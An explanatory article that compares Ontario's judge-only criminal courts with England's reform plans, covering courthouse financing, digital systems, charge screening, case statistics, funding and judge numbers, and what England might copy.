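Hyde was more interested in how Ontario paid for the building than in the trials held there. A private company borrowed the money for construction, and the public sector repays it, with financing costs, under a 34-year agreement. Britain stopped signing similar deals in 2018 after complaints about their high long-term cost. The court was trying cases without juries decades before it moved into the building, although the introduction to Hyde's article refers to reforms that "introduced judge-only trials".

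A large courthouse can make scheduling easier. If a trial collapses in one of 63 courtrooms, staff have a better chance of finding another trial that is ready than in a building with five. London's blitz court relies on the same advantage when it gathers similar cases at the Old Bailey. But some victims, defendants and witnesses have to travel further.

Lammy's description of the technology needs more qualification. In November 2021, Ontario announced its Courts Digital Transformation, a single online platform to replace paper procedures in both trial courts. *Ontario Delivering Digital Access to Courts* (2021), published by Today's Northumberland, quoted the attorney general, Doug Downey, calling it "a game-changer".

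Ontario is introducing its main digital court system in seven phases. The first phase, which covers family and civil work in Toronto, was due to start in 2025, according to the Ontario Ministry of the Attorney General's *Modernization and transformation*. That phase has since started, and Ontario Courts expects the system to reach Toronto's criminal cases in 2027 and the rest of the province after that. The criminal court Lammy visited therefore did not yet have the system.

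It may still have seemed paperless, because Ontario has separate digital tools for criminal cases. One of them, Criminal Justice Digital Design, lets police send electronic evidence to prosecutors, who pass it on to the defence. The court has also kept the Zoom hearings it began during the pandemic, mainly for the early stages of a case. These seem popular with lawyers and the public, though staff had to restrict access after people posted racist comments and disturbing images.

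The Ontario Ministry of the Attorney General reports that it had equipped about 145 of the province's courtrooms for video and hybrid hearings by 2024–25. The Ontario Court of Justice alone uses 680 courtrooms, so most still lacked the new equipment, even if some can hold video hearings in other ways.

Better software has not solved the problems with disclosing evidence. In 2023 the ministry told the public accounts committee that slow disclosure was one of its biggest difficulties in meeting the Jordan limits, because someone still has to review hours of video from phones and police cameras. Only 27 of Ontario's 47 police services had signed an agreement on who does what. In January 2026 a judge threw out charges against a Toronto teenager accused of killing a cat, after police lost track of photos and witness statements.

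The committee was following up a 2019 audit, which found that the ministry could not tell whether it was using its resources efficiently. The ministry said it had since fixed this with better case tracking and a model of prosecutors' workloads.

### What a fair comparison would need

Ontario's police normally charge a suspect before a prosecutor reviews the case, whereas in England the Crown Prosecution Service decides whether to charge in most serious cases. Ontario's courts therefore receive many weak cases that English prosecutors would have stopped earlier. These often end quickly, which lowers the average time per case and makes the court look faster.

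Figures from other provinces suggest that having prosecutors screen charges before they are laid matters a lot. Between 2017 and 2021, prosecutors withdrew or courts stayed 48 per cent of cases in Ontario. In British Columbia and Quebec, which have this screening, the figures were 31 per cent and about 9 per cent. The gap between those two provinces shows that screening is not the only cause. Ontario's ministry has considered moving to the English approach, partly because the Jordan clock does not run before a charge.

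The types of offence also differ. In 2019, 17 per cent of the Ontario Court's new cases were for failing to comply with an order, often a bail condition, and these cases took 90 days on average. In England, breaking a bail condition can lead to arrest but is not in itself an offence. A fair comparison would leave these cases out and match the rest by type. Sexual assault cases in the Ontario Court took 309 days on average, twice the average for all cases.

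The proportion of Ontario cases that ended before a trial date rose from 81 per cent in 2009 to 89 per cent in 2019, entirely because of withdrawals, which rose from 34 to 44 per cent of completed cases. Guilty pleas at that stage fell slightly, so the increase may not reflect greater efficiency.

Funding is harder to compare. Ontario spent C$686 million on running its courts in 2024–25, according to the Ontario Ministry of the Attorney General's *Accountability*. That is roughly £23 for each resident, compared with about £40 for each resident of England and Wales in the 2026–27 settlement. The true gap may be much smaller, because the English figure includes tribunals and Canada's federal government pays the judges of Ontario's Superior Court. The figures still suggest that Ontario is not simply outspending England, although its spending rose by 18 per cent in the two years to 2024–25.

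The number of judges is probably a bigger difference. The Ontario Court had 346 in September 2025, and was due to get ten more, for about 16 million people. At the same rate, England and Wales would need around 1,300 professional judges below the Crown Court, far more than the district judges who now sit in the magistrates' courts. Lammy planned to recruit more volunteer magistrates instead. Ontario has also promised nearly 700 more prosecutors, victim support workers and court staff, so its government evidently thinks the court needs more people as well as better technology.

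Comparisons within Ontario would be more useful than one between countries. Researchers could measure how much time juries add by comparing jury and judge-only trials for the same offence in the Superior Court. They would have to allow for defendants choosing a jury in the more complicated cases. They could assess the new courthouse by comparing Toronto's results before and after 2023 with those of other cities. This second comparison should be fairly easy because the Ontario Court of Justice publishes completion rates and times for each courthouse, with figures up to 2026 listed on its *Court Statistics* page.

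### What England could learn from Ontario

Ontario is good evidence that professional judges can try serious cases alone in a country with strong constitutional rights. Defendants charged with robbery can have a jury, yet in 2019 the Ontario Court completed 270 robbery cases after a trial without one. That so many defendants choose to do without a jury counts against the view that a fair trial always needs one.

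The Ontario Court of Justice is much weaker evidence that judge-only trials prevent backlogs. It has no juries but still built up a long queue, which gives some support to the English barristers who denied that juries had caused the delays. Juries may still add delay, since Ontario's queue might have been even longer with them, but rising caseloads and slow disclosure can overwhelm courts with or without juries.

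Some of Ontario's working methods would be easier to copy than the building. Ontario prosecutors' software flags every case that has been open for eight months, ten months before the Jordan limit. English courts could use a similar warning without adopting the limit. Lawyers in Ontario also discuss cases with a judge at "judicial pre-trials". The Ontario Court of Justice's *Introduction* to its recent history describes how the court developed best practices for these with a committee from across the justice system. England's new Case Progression Meetings have no judge present, so nobody can press the two sides to settle.

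England could also let Crown Court defendants choose trial by a judge alone, as Part 1 of the Leveson review proposed. This would be closer to Ontario's system than Lammy's plan was, and less controversial because nobody would lose the right to a jury. It might not save much time, though. A defendant who expects an acquittal may well choose a quicker trial, but one who hopes witnesses will give up has good reason to wait for a jury.
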